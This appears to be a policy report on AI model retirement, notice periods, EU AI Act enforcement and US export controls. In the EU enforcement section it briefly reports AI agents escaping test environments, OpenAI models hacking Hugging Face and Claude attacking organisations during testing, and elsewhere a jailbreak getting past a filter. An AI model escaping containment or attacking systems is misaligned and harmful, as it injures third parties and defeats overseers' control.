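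Sometimes the replacement doesn't work. In a reply to *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one programmer complained that a newer model gave false answers 90% of the time on a simple task that an older one had handled reliably. This is one person's account of one task, but it shows why users have to test a replacement before they switch. If the insurer had the same problem, it would need to find another supplier in the time it had set aside for rewriting instructions.

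Starting early isn't always possible either. Another forum post, *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*, describes a customer who wanted to plan ahead for a June 2026 shutdown but found that the newer models were all still previews. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash, the stable model it then recommended as a replacement for Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 19 May, 29 days before the shutdown date the customer was planning for. Google postponed the shutdown to October, but a notice period is useful only once a stable replacement is available.

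### Research that nobody can rerun

Once a model is retired, no one can repeat an experiment that used it. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, estimated how often this will happen in medicine. They used a GPT-4o-based program to identify the models researchers had used, based on the abstracts of tens of thousands of papers published between 2022 and March 2026. Two people checked 50 of the program's results and found it about 96% accurate.

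The team then looked up retirement dates for the 50 most common models, which accounted for 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of the mentions, the model had a retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. In 256 mentions, or 2.9%, the developer had retired the model before the paper came out. The share was much higher for Claude Sonnet 3.5, with a third of the 172 medical papers that named it appearing after its retirement.

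The 41.6% figure is out of date. Wolfrath and colleagues checked the developers' pages in July 2026, when GPT-4o still had no general retirement date, so they counted its 1,318 mentions as safe. OpenAI has since announced one. Adding all of those mentions would raise the share to about 56%, but the true figure is somewhat lower because papers published before mid-January 2025 fall outside the two-year limit. The researchers also used a version of GPT-4o to read the abstracts, and that version is due to disappear from OpenAI's API in January 2027.

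Retiring a model doesn't make earlier findings about it false. If a paper reports that GPT-4 could summarise radiology reports accurately, another team can test whether a current model can too, and doctors may care more about that answer. But if the two results differ, nobody can tell without access to GPT-4 whether the first was wrong or the models behave differently. This uncertainty matters most for claims about one model's safety or bias.

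Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require papers to name the exact version of a model, not just its family. They also recommend open-weight models for work that must be repeatable, with a copy of the weights stored alongside the paper. The second proposal would solve the problem more fully, but it would stop researchers from studying the models most patients and doctors use. Commercial models made up 77.7% of the mentions. Developers could help by giving researchers access to stored models on request, as Anthropic does with Opus 3.

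### Changes without an announcement

A developer can also change a model without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses its title phrase for undisclosed changes that materially affect what users see. The developer might retrain the model, rewrite the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation, adjust a safety filter or send some requests to a cheaper model. For users who relied on the old behaviour, the effect is the same as withdrawing the model without notice.

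The two researchers scored nine developers and seven hosting companies on what they disclose about such changes. The developers averaged 44% of the available points, with OpenAI and Cohere at about 62% and Meta lowest at 22%. All nine put version labels on their API models, but only five documented a label that always refers to the same version. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months, so a program that used that name would have switched models repeatedly without any change to its code.

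Chat users can find out even less, because none of the seven developers that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated version the chatbot is using on a given day. None of the nine developers offers outsiders a way to confirm that the model they reach is the one described in its safety report. When a developer publishes tests showing that a model refuses dangerous requests, users have to trust that the tested version is still running.

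The scores measure disclosure, so they don't count how many silent changes developers made. A developer with a low score might rarely change its models. One person did the scoring, although a second checked the evidence. Still, better disclosure is clearly possible. The hosting company Replicate, for example, gives each model version a code computed from its contents, so users can check later that nothing has changed.

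Abraham and Bucknall propose that developers should have to repeat their safety tests after a large change in a model's abilities or refusals, update their documents after a measurable drift in behaviour, and log any change to filters or hidden instructions. They don't discuss the risk that a public log could help attackers. If a developer tightens a filter because someone has found a way past it, an immediate and detailed entry could point others to the weakness. Briefly delaying log entries about security fixes would remove most of that risk.

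### Cutting off particular customers

Developers sometimes stop selling a model to certain customers while still offering it to others. Four cases from 2024 and 2025 show how little warning those customers may get.

| When | Developer | Who lost access | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2024 | OpenAI | API users in China and other countries it doesn't serve | About two weeks |
| June 2025 | Anthropic | Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software | Under five days |
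| July 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Apparently none |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Companies more than half owned from China or other unsupported regions | None |

In early June 2025, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all of the company's direct access to its Claude 3 models. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. The purchase fell through, and Windsurf regained access to Claude under a different owner. Programmers who paid Windsurf for Claude had no part in the dispute, but they could still use Claude elsewhere, so most were only inconvenienced. Windsurf risked losing them as customers.

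Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access in July 2025 under a clause against using Claude to build competing products. Abraham and Bucknall cite press reports that OpenAI's benchmarking of Claude against other models was among the concerns. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. Six of the nine developers in the scorecard have terms that could restrict such tests. If a developer can cut off anyone who publishes an unflattering comparison, outsiders have a reason not to publish one.

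The Chinese cases had more to do with law and security. OpenAI had never officially offered its API in China, but many programmers there had found ways to use it. In late June 2024, OpenAI e-mailed them to say it would start blocking them on 9 July. Anthropic's September 2025 rule was based on ownership instead of location, so a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore lost access too. Anthropic argued that such firms could be forced to share data with the Chinese government and could use Claude's answers to train rival models.

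Distillation of this kind is a good reason for short notice, because a firm could use the whole notice period to collect the model's answers. The argument is weaker for the Singapore subsidiary that uses Claude to answer customers' e-mails. Anthropic could have let such companies keep using Claude for a few weeks, with a cap on their use.

### Should minimum notice be binding?

Anthropic's main reason for retiring models is that the cost and complexity of serving them rise roughly in proportion to their number. Google likewise said it had closed the Gemini 2.5 models to new users to protect capacity. This argument is persuasive when releases come quickly. Google launched four main versions of its Flash model between May and September 2026. If it had to run each one for six months after announcing its retirement, the old versions would use computers that could otherwise serve newer customers.

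Companies retire fewer models for safety reasons than their language about "safer and more capable models" might suggest. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in its API for most of a year after removing it from ChatGPT, which it is unlikely to have done if it thought the model was dangerous, and its three-month notice for GPT-4o cited no safety problem. A real safety problem justifies an exception to any minimum notice period, but the developer should have to say that it is using the exception.

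Developers can reasonably refuse to sell to a competitor, but competition is a poor reason to cut off that competitor's customers with little notice. A month's notice would have let Windsurf's users finish their work and given OpenAI little benefit.

A promised notice period protects customers only if the developer keeps the promise for as long as they depend on the model. Anthropic cut its minimum from six months to 60 days, and OpenAI gave half the notice it had promised. Supporters of voluntary rules can say that customers are free to choose a supplier with longer notice, or an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw, but a small business can't negotiate a better contract and will already have built its product by the time the terms change.

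If the law required six months' notice before retiring finished models, developers could avoid it by keeping the preview label on for longer, and customers might end up with less protection than they have now. OpenAI allows itself to retire a preview with about two weeks' notice, and in early 2026 Google gave 11 days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

It would be easier to justify a rule that holds each developer to the notice it advertised when the customer signed up, with a declared exception for safety and legal orders. Developers could still choose 60 days or six months, and customers could compare offers that they knew would last. The rule would do little for ChatGPT subscribers, though, because OpenAI has never promised them a number of days, so a legislator would have to set one. Thirty days would have doubled the notice that GPT-4o's users got. OpenAI would have had to run the model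 for them for another 15 days, and it was already keeping the model online for its API customers.

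## Rules that set their dates in advance: the EU AI Act and US export rules

A developer that promises six months' notice can later shorten that period, but a date written into law is public and only another law can change it. The European Union set dates this way in its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. US export officials have also published dates in advance, though at other times they have acted without warning.

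### The AI Act's dates for general-purpose models

The Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. They must document their models, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also notify the Commission of those models, and assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as large-scale cyberattacks.

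| Date | What changes for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can investigate and fine developers |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties begin for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |

Developers therefore had a year to prepare, then a second year in which they had to obey the rules but the European Commission couldn't punish them. During that second year, the Commission's AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it asked developers how they assess risks and pressed them to improve. Most developers of the largest models also signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.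 X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting its new powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them 29 August, a Saturday. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, gives Monday 24 August, which is more likely.

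Some of the requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor taken part in the informal talks. A few may offer only older models, which the Act doesn't cover until 2027. The rest had known about the duty for two years and had been breaking the law for a year. The long lead time evidently helped companies that already meant to comply, but did little to persuade the others.

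The extra time for older models has mattered less than legislators probably expected, because developers retire models quickly. GPT-4o, for example, doesn't have to meet the Act's requirements until August 2027, months after OpenAI shuts down the last versions in its API. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in mid-2026, had to comply from their first day on sale.

### The power to withdraw a model

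The Commission's strongest measure against a general-purpose model is to request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The firm expects the Commission to use withdrawal only in serious cases.

If the Commission follows its usual approach, a developer would go through several steps first:

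1. The AI Office raises its concerns in informal talks.
2. If those fail, it sends a formal request for information, which has to state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
3. If the answers are insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* page shows that it can demand access through the API and ask for source code, and that outside experts can do the testing.
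4. The AI Office opens a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer to reduce the risk. The Commission can make those commitments binding and close the case.
5. The Commission requests changes to the model, or its withdrawal.

The Commission could skip some of these steps. Under Article 93, as the European Commission publishes it, the AI Office "may" hold a structured dialogue. The article requires an evaluation before measures against a systemic risk can be ordered, but withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Article 94 gives developers a right to be heard, taken from the EU's general product safety rules. They normally get at least ten working days to respond, but the authority can dispense with this in urgent cases. So the Commission could in principle act almost as suddenly as Lutnick did in June 2026 or Italy's data protection authority did in 2023. None of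 these articles gives the model's users a notice period.

Still, the European procedure makes it easier to settle a dispute before anyone loses access. Anthropic made its commitments to the US government while Fable 5 was offline, whereas Article 93 lets a developer make similar commitments, which become legally binding, while its model is still running.

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had used the withdrawal power. The first test of its wider powers will most likely concern AI agents that broke out of test environments that summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. The Commission asked both companies for details in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission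 planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

Taking a model off the market would be a poor remedy for these incidents, since its developer could go on testing it in its own laboratory. The Act also exempts research. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), people familiar with the plans think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act reaches that far. Legislators wrote most of these rules for models that companies put on sale, but the first big test of the rules, two years later, comes from accidents during testing.

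The Commission also has practical reasons to be cautious. Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and that the Commission has asked for 38 more. President Trump has accused the EU of "robbing" American companies with its fines, and would presumably object more strongly if it took a leading American model off the market. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants strict enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years". She urged the Commission to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. The threat of withdrawal has probably had more influence in private talks so far than a formal withdrawal order will have any time soon, but nobody outside those talks can check this.

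### Postponed duties for high-risk systems

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed some of the AI Act's duties beyond their published dates and added a new ban. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

The delay mainly affects "high-risk" systems. These include software used for sensitive decisions, such as screening job applicants, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices.

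| Rule | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on "nudification" and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

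According to the amendment, the EU delayed the rules because the technical standards explaining how to comply weren't ready, and some member countries hadn't set up the authorities to supervise companies. A maker of hiring software, for example, had a deadline but no agreed way to show that it complied.

The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Parliament voted for it on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave final approval on 29 June, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

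This was hard on firms that had prepared. For eight months, a company selling hiring software had to plan for a legal deadline without knowing whether a proposal to postpone it would pass. If it did the work on time, it paid for testing and paperwork 16 months before its competitors had to, and it may have to redo some of that work when the standards arrive. Makers of AI-enabled machinery could have wasted more, because the amendment took machinery out of most of the AI Act. The Commission will put equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

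A late postponement also changes how firms prepare for the next deadline. Suppose a firm that prepares early must redo €100,000 of work if the deadline moves, and a firm that waits must spend an extra €200,000 rushing if the deadline holds.

| Chance the firm gives to a postponement | Expected extra cost of preparing early | Expected extra cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | €25,000 | €150,000 |
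| 50% | €50,000 | €100,000 |
| 75% | €75,000 | €50,000 |

With these invented figures, waiting is the better choice if the firm thinks the chance of a postponement is above two-thirds. Few firms would have put the chance that high in 2024, but more might for the December 2027 date. If enough firms wait, the EU will come under pressure to postpone again because so many won't be ready.

The firms that prepared didn't waste all their work. Much of the documentation will still be useful, and an employer choosing hiring software may prefer a product already checked for bias. The EU was probably right to postpone, because enforcing the rules without standards would have left companies guessing what counted as compliance, which could have been worse for everyone. But it knew in November 2025 that the standards were late, and it could have passed a short law that winter to move the dates and debated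 the rest of the amendment afterwards.

The Commission originally wanted the new start date to depend on when the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The final law sets fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around, but the standards may not be ready by then.

The amendment also clarifies an exemption for products already on the market. If a company has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption spares companies from reworking old products, but it also gives them a reason to launch a system in November 2027 and then avoid significant changes to it.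 A company might even put off a safety improvement because it could bring the system under the full rules.

### A ban with four months' warning

The same amendment banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. It began to apply on 2 December 2026, 128 days after the amendment entered into force. In January, the Commission had already opened an investigation under a different law into the social network X, after such images made with X's Grok tool appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

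Companies may not sell a system intended to make such images, or a general image generator that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lacks reasonable safeguards. Unlike the high-risk duties, the ban has no exemption for systems already on sale.

Four months seems reasonable for a general image generator. Its developer may need to clean the training data, retrain the model to refuse, add filters and check that they don't block medical illustrations. But a company whose only product undresses people in photographs had nothing to redesign and needed only a day to shut down. The remaining months just let it keep selling where criminal law or other rules didn't already stop it. The EU could have banned apps built for this purpose as soon as the amendment entered into force and given everyone else until December.

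### Three timings for US export controls

US export officials chose very different lead times for three restrictions on AI technology between January 2025 and November 2026.

| | AI Diffusion Rule | H20 letter | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | January 2025 | 9 April 2025 | 16 November 2026 |
| What it restricted | AI chips and the weights of advanced closed models | Nvidia's H20 chip, mainly for China | Chips in data centres that serve Chinese and certain other companies |
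| Time before it applied | Four months for most duties, a year for the rest | None | Three days for new business, 90 more for existing services |
| Public comments | Due the day most duties began | None | Due 60 days after publication |
| Outcome | Dropped before its main date | Charge of $4.5 billion for Nvidia | In its transition period in early December 2026 |

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. The rule sorted countries into tiers that determined how easily they could buy advanced American chips, and it added a licence requirement for the weights of the most capable closed models. Companities had to comply with most of it from 15 May 2025 and with the rest from 15 January 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The public comment period also ended on 15 May, which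 left officials almost no time to read the last comments or change the rule before companies had to comply with most of it.

Nvidia publicly attacked the US export rule from the day it came out. In May, two days before the main compliance date, the new Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Companies that had spent four months preparing were in much the same position as Europe's hiring-software makers a year later.

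Dropping the rule by announcement also caused confusion, because its text stayed in the regulations. Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the announcement made it unclear whether this requirement still applied. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, settled the question only on 31 May 2026, when it said the requirement had never lapsed. In the meantime, an exporter who believed the restrictions were gone could have broken the law by shipping chips to a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary.

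The licence requirement for model weights also stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026, when the bureau repealed it along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. Lutnick relied on other provisions when he restricted Fable 5 in June. To restrict another model, officials will probably have to write a new rule or send another letter.

### What no notice cost Nvidia

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers and made it weak enough to stay within the 2023 export limits. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the chip to China. The notice came in a letter that applied only to Nvidia and took effect immediately, the same kind of letter that Anthropic received a year later. Nvidia disclosed the requirement in a securities filing on 15 April and warned of charges of up to about $5.5 billion for unsold chips and orders already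 placed with suppliers.

The actual charge was $4.5 billion, according to Nvidia's results for the quarter that ended on 27 April. The company said it had reused some materials. It also could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. It recovered $180 million of the charge in the following quarter by selling some of the chips to a customer outside China.

Notice would have saved Nvidia much of this money, but largely by letting it sell the chips that the government wanted to keep out of China. Nvidia's quarter began on 27 January, and it sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the 72 days before the letter, or about $64 million a day. At that rate, it would have sold almost $6 billion more during a 90-day notice period, and Chinese buyers who knew the deadline might have ordered more than that.

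A chip that has reached China can run for years, and the US government can't switch it off. Users of a hosted model lose it when access ends, so they have nothing to stockpile unless they are collecting its answers for distillation. The H20 letter is therefore a weak precedent for cutting off a model like Fable 5 without warning.

Officials could have reduced the harm to Nvidia without letting China buy more chips. They could have capped Nvidia's sales to China at the usual rate and told the company privately in January that a restriction was coming, so that it could cancel orders with suppliers. Nvidia would still have had a reason to lobby against the restriction, and a leak would have set off the rush that officials wanted to avoid.

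It's also unclear how much acting quickly achieved. In July 2025, Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences for the H20. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. A sudden restriction makes most sense when the government means to keep it, but officials began to relax this one after about three months.

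### Ninety days for remote access

China's AI companies can use advanced chips without owning them by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 is meant to limit this. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or about two dozen other places. The threshold is a "total processing performance" of 12 million, equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also requires a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

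The rule controls the use of the chips rather than treating a remote session as an export, which would have raised the same legal doubts as the order against Fable 5. According to the National Law Review (2026), the control also applies to chips that a data centre already has, so a centre in Germany that starts renting out enough of them to a Chinese firm would need permission.

The time companies got depended on how far they had already committed themselves. All the periods run from official publication, which the government had scheduled for 19 November, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

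| Who | Time after publication | Date, if published as scheduled |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers making new shipments, and data centres starting new rentals | None | 19 November 2026 |
| Suppliers with chips already in transit | 30 days | 19 December 2026 |
| Data centres already serving the restricted companies | 90 days | 17 February 2027 |

This restriction is better designed than either of the earlier ones. Chinese companies can finish work on the computers they already rent, but they can't use the transition period to rent many more. Three more months of training on the existing machines could be enough to complete a model, which is a real drawback, although the companies had already been renting those machines for months.

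In practice, data centres have less than 90 days to apply, because they must have a licence by the end of that period. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company and applies on 1 December. BIS decides case by case. If it hasn't answered by 17 February, the operator has to reduce the customer's rental to below the threshold, even if BIS would have approved the licence in March. BIS could avoid this by letting anyone who applied early continue until it decides.

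This time the comment period closes about four weeks before the transition ends, so the bureau has a chance to correct mistakes before they affect existing customers. Katten found one possible mistake. The rule exempts computing power used only for recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, but according to its introduction, operators serving these systems need a licence after 90 days. A company that relies on the exemption would want the bureau to clarify this before February.

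### When a published date can be trusted

Governments have not always kept the dates they published. The EU kept its dates for general-purpose models, but it postponed the deadline for high-risk systems six days before it was due to apply. The US government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply. In the last two cases, companies that had waited did better than those that had prepared.

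It is hard to say how much of this was due to lobbying. The EU amendment mentions consultations in which companies complained about the burden of the rules, but officials would have had to deal with the missing standards anyway. The AI Diffusion Rule was politically weak because one administration wrote it and left the next to enforce it. The four months' notice gave Trump's officials time to drop the rule before it cost exporters much beyond their preparations. Whether that is a failure or an advantage of long notice depends on whether one thinks the rule was necessary or bad policy.

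Advance dates should also give courts time to rule before a restriction takes effect, as the Pentagon's six-month phase-out partly did. They help less with export controls, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts these controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its ordinary provisions for court review. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but it can't count on the usual argument that they failed to give good reasons. Legion LegalTech would have had to overcome this exemption for part of its suit over Fable 5. An exporter can therefore use a few months' notice mainly to rearrange its business and ask officials to change the rule.

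## How a notice period could be set: the trade-off and the proposals

Legislators can set a rule about paperwork or hiring software to take effect years later, but officials who learn that a model may be dangerous have to choose a notice period within hours. Officials in Italy in 2023 and in Washington in June 2026 gave no notice. A short formula shows what the choice of notice period depends on. Several bills in Congress would require officials who restrict a model to give reasons, hear the developer and let the order expire.

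### A model of the trade-off

The model here is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a government has decided that a hosted model must go offline and has to choose n, the number of days of notice. Each extra day brings an expected harm of h, which is the chance that someone uses the model to do serious damage that day multiplied by the size of the damage. With no notice, the shutdown disrupts users at a total cost of C. Notice lowers that cost as users move to something else, quickly at first and then more slowly. The Greek letter τ (tau) stands for the number of days users need to remove about 63% of the disruption. The total cost is then

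h·n + C·e^(−n/τ)

where e is about 2.718. Harm grows with each day of notice while disruption shrinks, and the total is lowest when one more day would add as much harm as it saves in disruption. That happens at

n = τ·ln(C/(hτ))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first day of notice saves roughly C/τ, so if h is at least that large (in other words, if hτ is at least C), the best notice is zero. With C = 100 and τ = 10 days:

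| Harm per day (h) | Best notice | Harm during notice | Disruption left | Total cost | Total with no notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 days | 23 | 10 | 33 | 100 |
| 5 | 7 days | 35 | 50 | 85 | 100 |
| 10 | None | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When h is 5, even the best notice period saves only 15 compared with an immediate shutdown, so giving no notice isn't a terrible mistake. In this example, giving too much notice is worse than giving too little. If officials give 23 days because they think h is 1 when it is really 5, the total is 125. If they make the opposite mistake and give 7 days when h is only 1, the total is 57 instead of 33.

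People who adapt slowly don't always get more notice under the formula. If h is 5 and a hospital has a τ of 20 days, the hospital gets no notice, because each day would help it so little. This seemingly perverse result comes from giving everyone the same h. Hospital staff with verified accounts are much less likely to attack a power grid than an anonymous stranger is, so the hospital's h could be lower. If it is 0.1, the hospital's best notice is 78 days. This is a good argument for setting different dates for different groups instead of one date for everybody.

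The formula leaves a lot out. It assumes that everyone reads the announcement at once, but Kim found that most programmers replaced a retired model only after it had stopped working. It also puts deaths and lost working hours on one scale, which requires a moral judgement that can't be calculated. Nobody can measure h with much confidence. The formula is mainly useful for getting people who disagree about notice to say whether the dispute is over the danger, the disruption or how fast users can move.

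### Doubtful evidence and public warnings

Doubt about the evidence lowers h. Suppose h is 10 if a reported jailbreak works as alleged and zero if it doesn't. An official who thinks the report has a 50% chance of being right should set h to 5, which gives a week's notice. If the chance is 10%, h is 1 and the best notice is 23 days.

This treats the official's doubt as fixed, but a few days of testing might settle it. The official could leave the model running during the tests or suspend it until they finish. Leaving it running for two days with h at 5 would cause a loss of 10. Suspending it for two days might cause a larger or smaller loss, depending on how many users can put off their work. The loss would be smaller than in an open-ended shutdown, because customers who know the model will be back in two days needn't rebuild anything. An early expiry date therefore reduces the loss from a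 fast order when the evidence is weak.

A public warning can instead raise h. If announcing a flaw raises h from 1 to 5, the best notice falls from 23 days to 7. How much h rises depends on what the announcement reveals. An attacker learns less from "This model closes on 1 March for security reasons" than from a description of the technique, though even the shorter notice suggests that there is something to find. Officials can avoid alerting attackers by telling only the developer first, but ordinary users then lose days they could have spent preparing.

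### Limiting part of a model

Officials can sometimes reduce h without taking a model offline. Suppose that h is 5 and that blocking one function immediately cuts it to 1, but causes 10 of the 100 units of disruption. If the rest of the model still has to close, the best notice period is now 22 days and the total loss is about 42, compared with 85 for a full shutdown with the best notice period. The developer might also fix the fault in those 22 days, in which case the rest of the model could stay online.

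| Measure | Danger it reduces | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block one function | Misuse of that function | People with harmless uses for it |
| Cap the number of requests | Large automated attacks and distillation | Heavy users |
| Admit only vetted users | Anonymous misuse | People who can't or won't prove who they are |
| Send requests to an older model | Anything that only the newer model can do | People who need the newer model's abilities |

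Anthropic combined the first and last of these measures when it brought Fable 5 back in July with the new classifier. A cruder filter that sent everything resembling security work to Opus 4.8 might have been possible on the first night. Programmers would have strongly disliked it, but it would not have affected people who used Fable 5 for unrelated work such as translating contracts.

Officials had a fair objection to that idea, because the reported technique had just got past a filter. A partial limit works only as well as the people setting it understand the fault. For example, after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave airlines three days to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, and other 737 MAXs kept flying. A second one crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA then grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months.

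### How other industries act first and review later

Regulators in other industries often have to act before they know everything, and some have fixed time limits for what follows.

| Field | First step | Time limits |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (FAA emergency airworthiness directive) | Order binds owners and operators on receipt | Public comments after it takes effect, usually for 45 days |
| Food (US mandatory recall) | Company gets a chance to recall the food voluntarily, then an order to stop selling it | Informal hearing within two days of the order |
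| Consumer products (US fast-track recall) | Company reports a possible serious hazard within 24 hours | Recall starts within 20 working days of the report |
| Cars (US safety recall) | Maker tells the regulator within five working days of finding a defect | Letters to owners within 60 days of that report |
| Software flaws (Google's Project Zero team) | Researchers tell the maker privately | Details normally public after 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw |

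The FAA used its emergency procedure again on 6 January 2024, a day after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. It grounded 171 aircraft until airlines had inspected them, and approved the inspection method 18 days later. Fable 5 was offline for about as long. But the FAA's order covered only aircraft with that kind of panel, and airlines knew from the start that they could fly them again after an inspection, whereas Lutnick did not specify in his letter any fix that would let Fable 5 return.

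Publicly describing a jailbreak makes it more dangerous, whereas the FAA can describe a loose aircraft panel without adding to the danger. An inspector can also check that a bolt is tight, but no test can show that nobody will ever get past a model's filters.

Recalling cars or toasters is slower than withdrawing a hosted model, partly because somebody has to find the owners. The developer of a hosted model can reach every copy in an evening, but its customers need time to find a replacement. Most drivers keep their recalled car until a dealer repairs it for free, while customers who lose a model have nothing to use in the meantime. Withdrawing an open-weight model is more like recalling a product that every owner can copy.

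Software disclosure is the best match because attackers may read those announcements too. Project Zero's seven-day limit applies when h is already high, since delay then protects the maker's reputation more than its customers. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, normally allows 45 days. However, these deadlines determine when the public learns the details, and the product usually stays in use throughout. A software maker can also often fix a bug permanently, whereas a blocked jailbreak may work again the following week with new wording.

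The food rule is the most useful model for reviewing an order quickly. A hearing within two days gives a company little time to prepare, but Lutnick could have learned at one on Sunday 14 June that Anthropic disputed what Amazon's report showed. A hospital or a bank could also have described its losses, if the rules had let customers speak.

### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's draft bill

Two days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, asked in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a law that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed testing. He compares frontier models to aircraft and wants qualified outsiders to test them for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also asks for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", but does not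 specify a notice period in days.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would lock in its own dominance. The cost of testing is less of a burden for a company that already does a lot of it. But the proposed rules would apply only to developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, so small start-ups would be exempt.

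The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay sets out several ways to use the power. In one, the agency would have to sue to restrict a model, but in an emergency it could restrict the model first, and the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another safeguard would let the agency act only on a specific failing, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant danger, and not on its own assessment of risk. Amazon's report might not have been enough under that rule, because the framework requires evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer.

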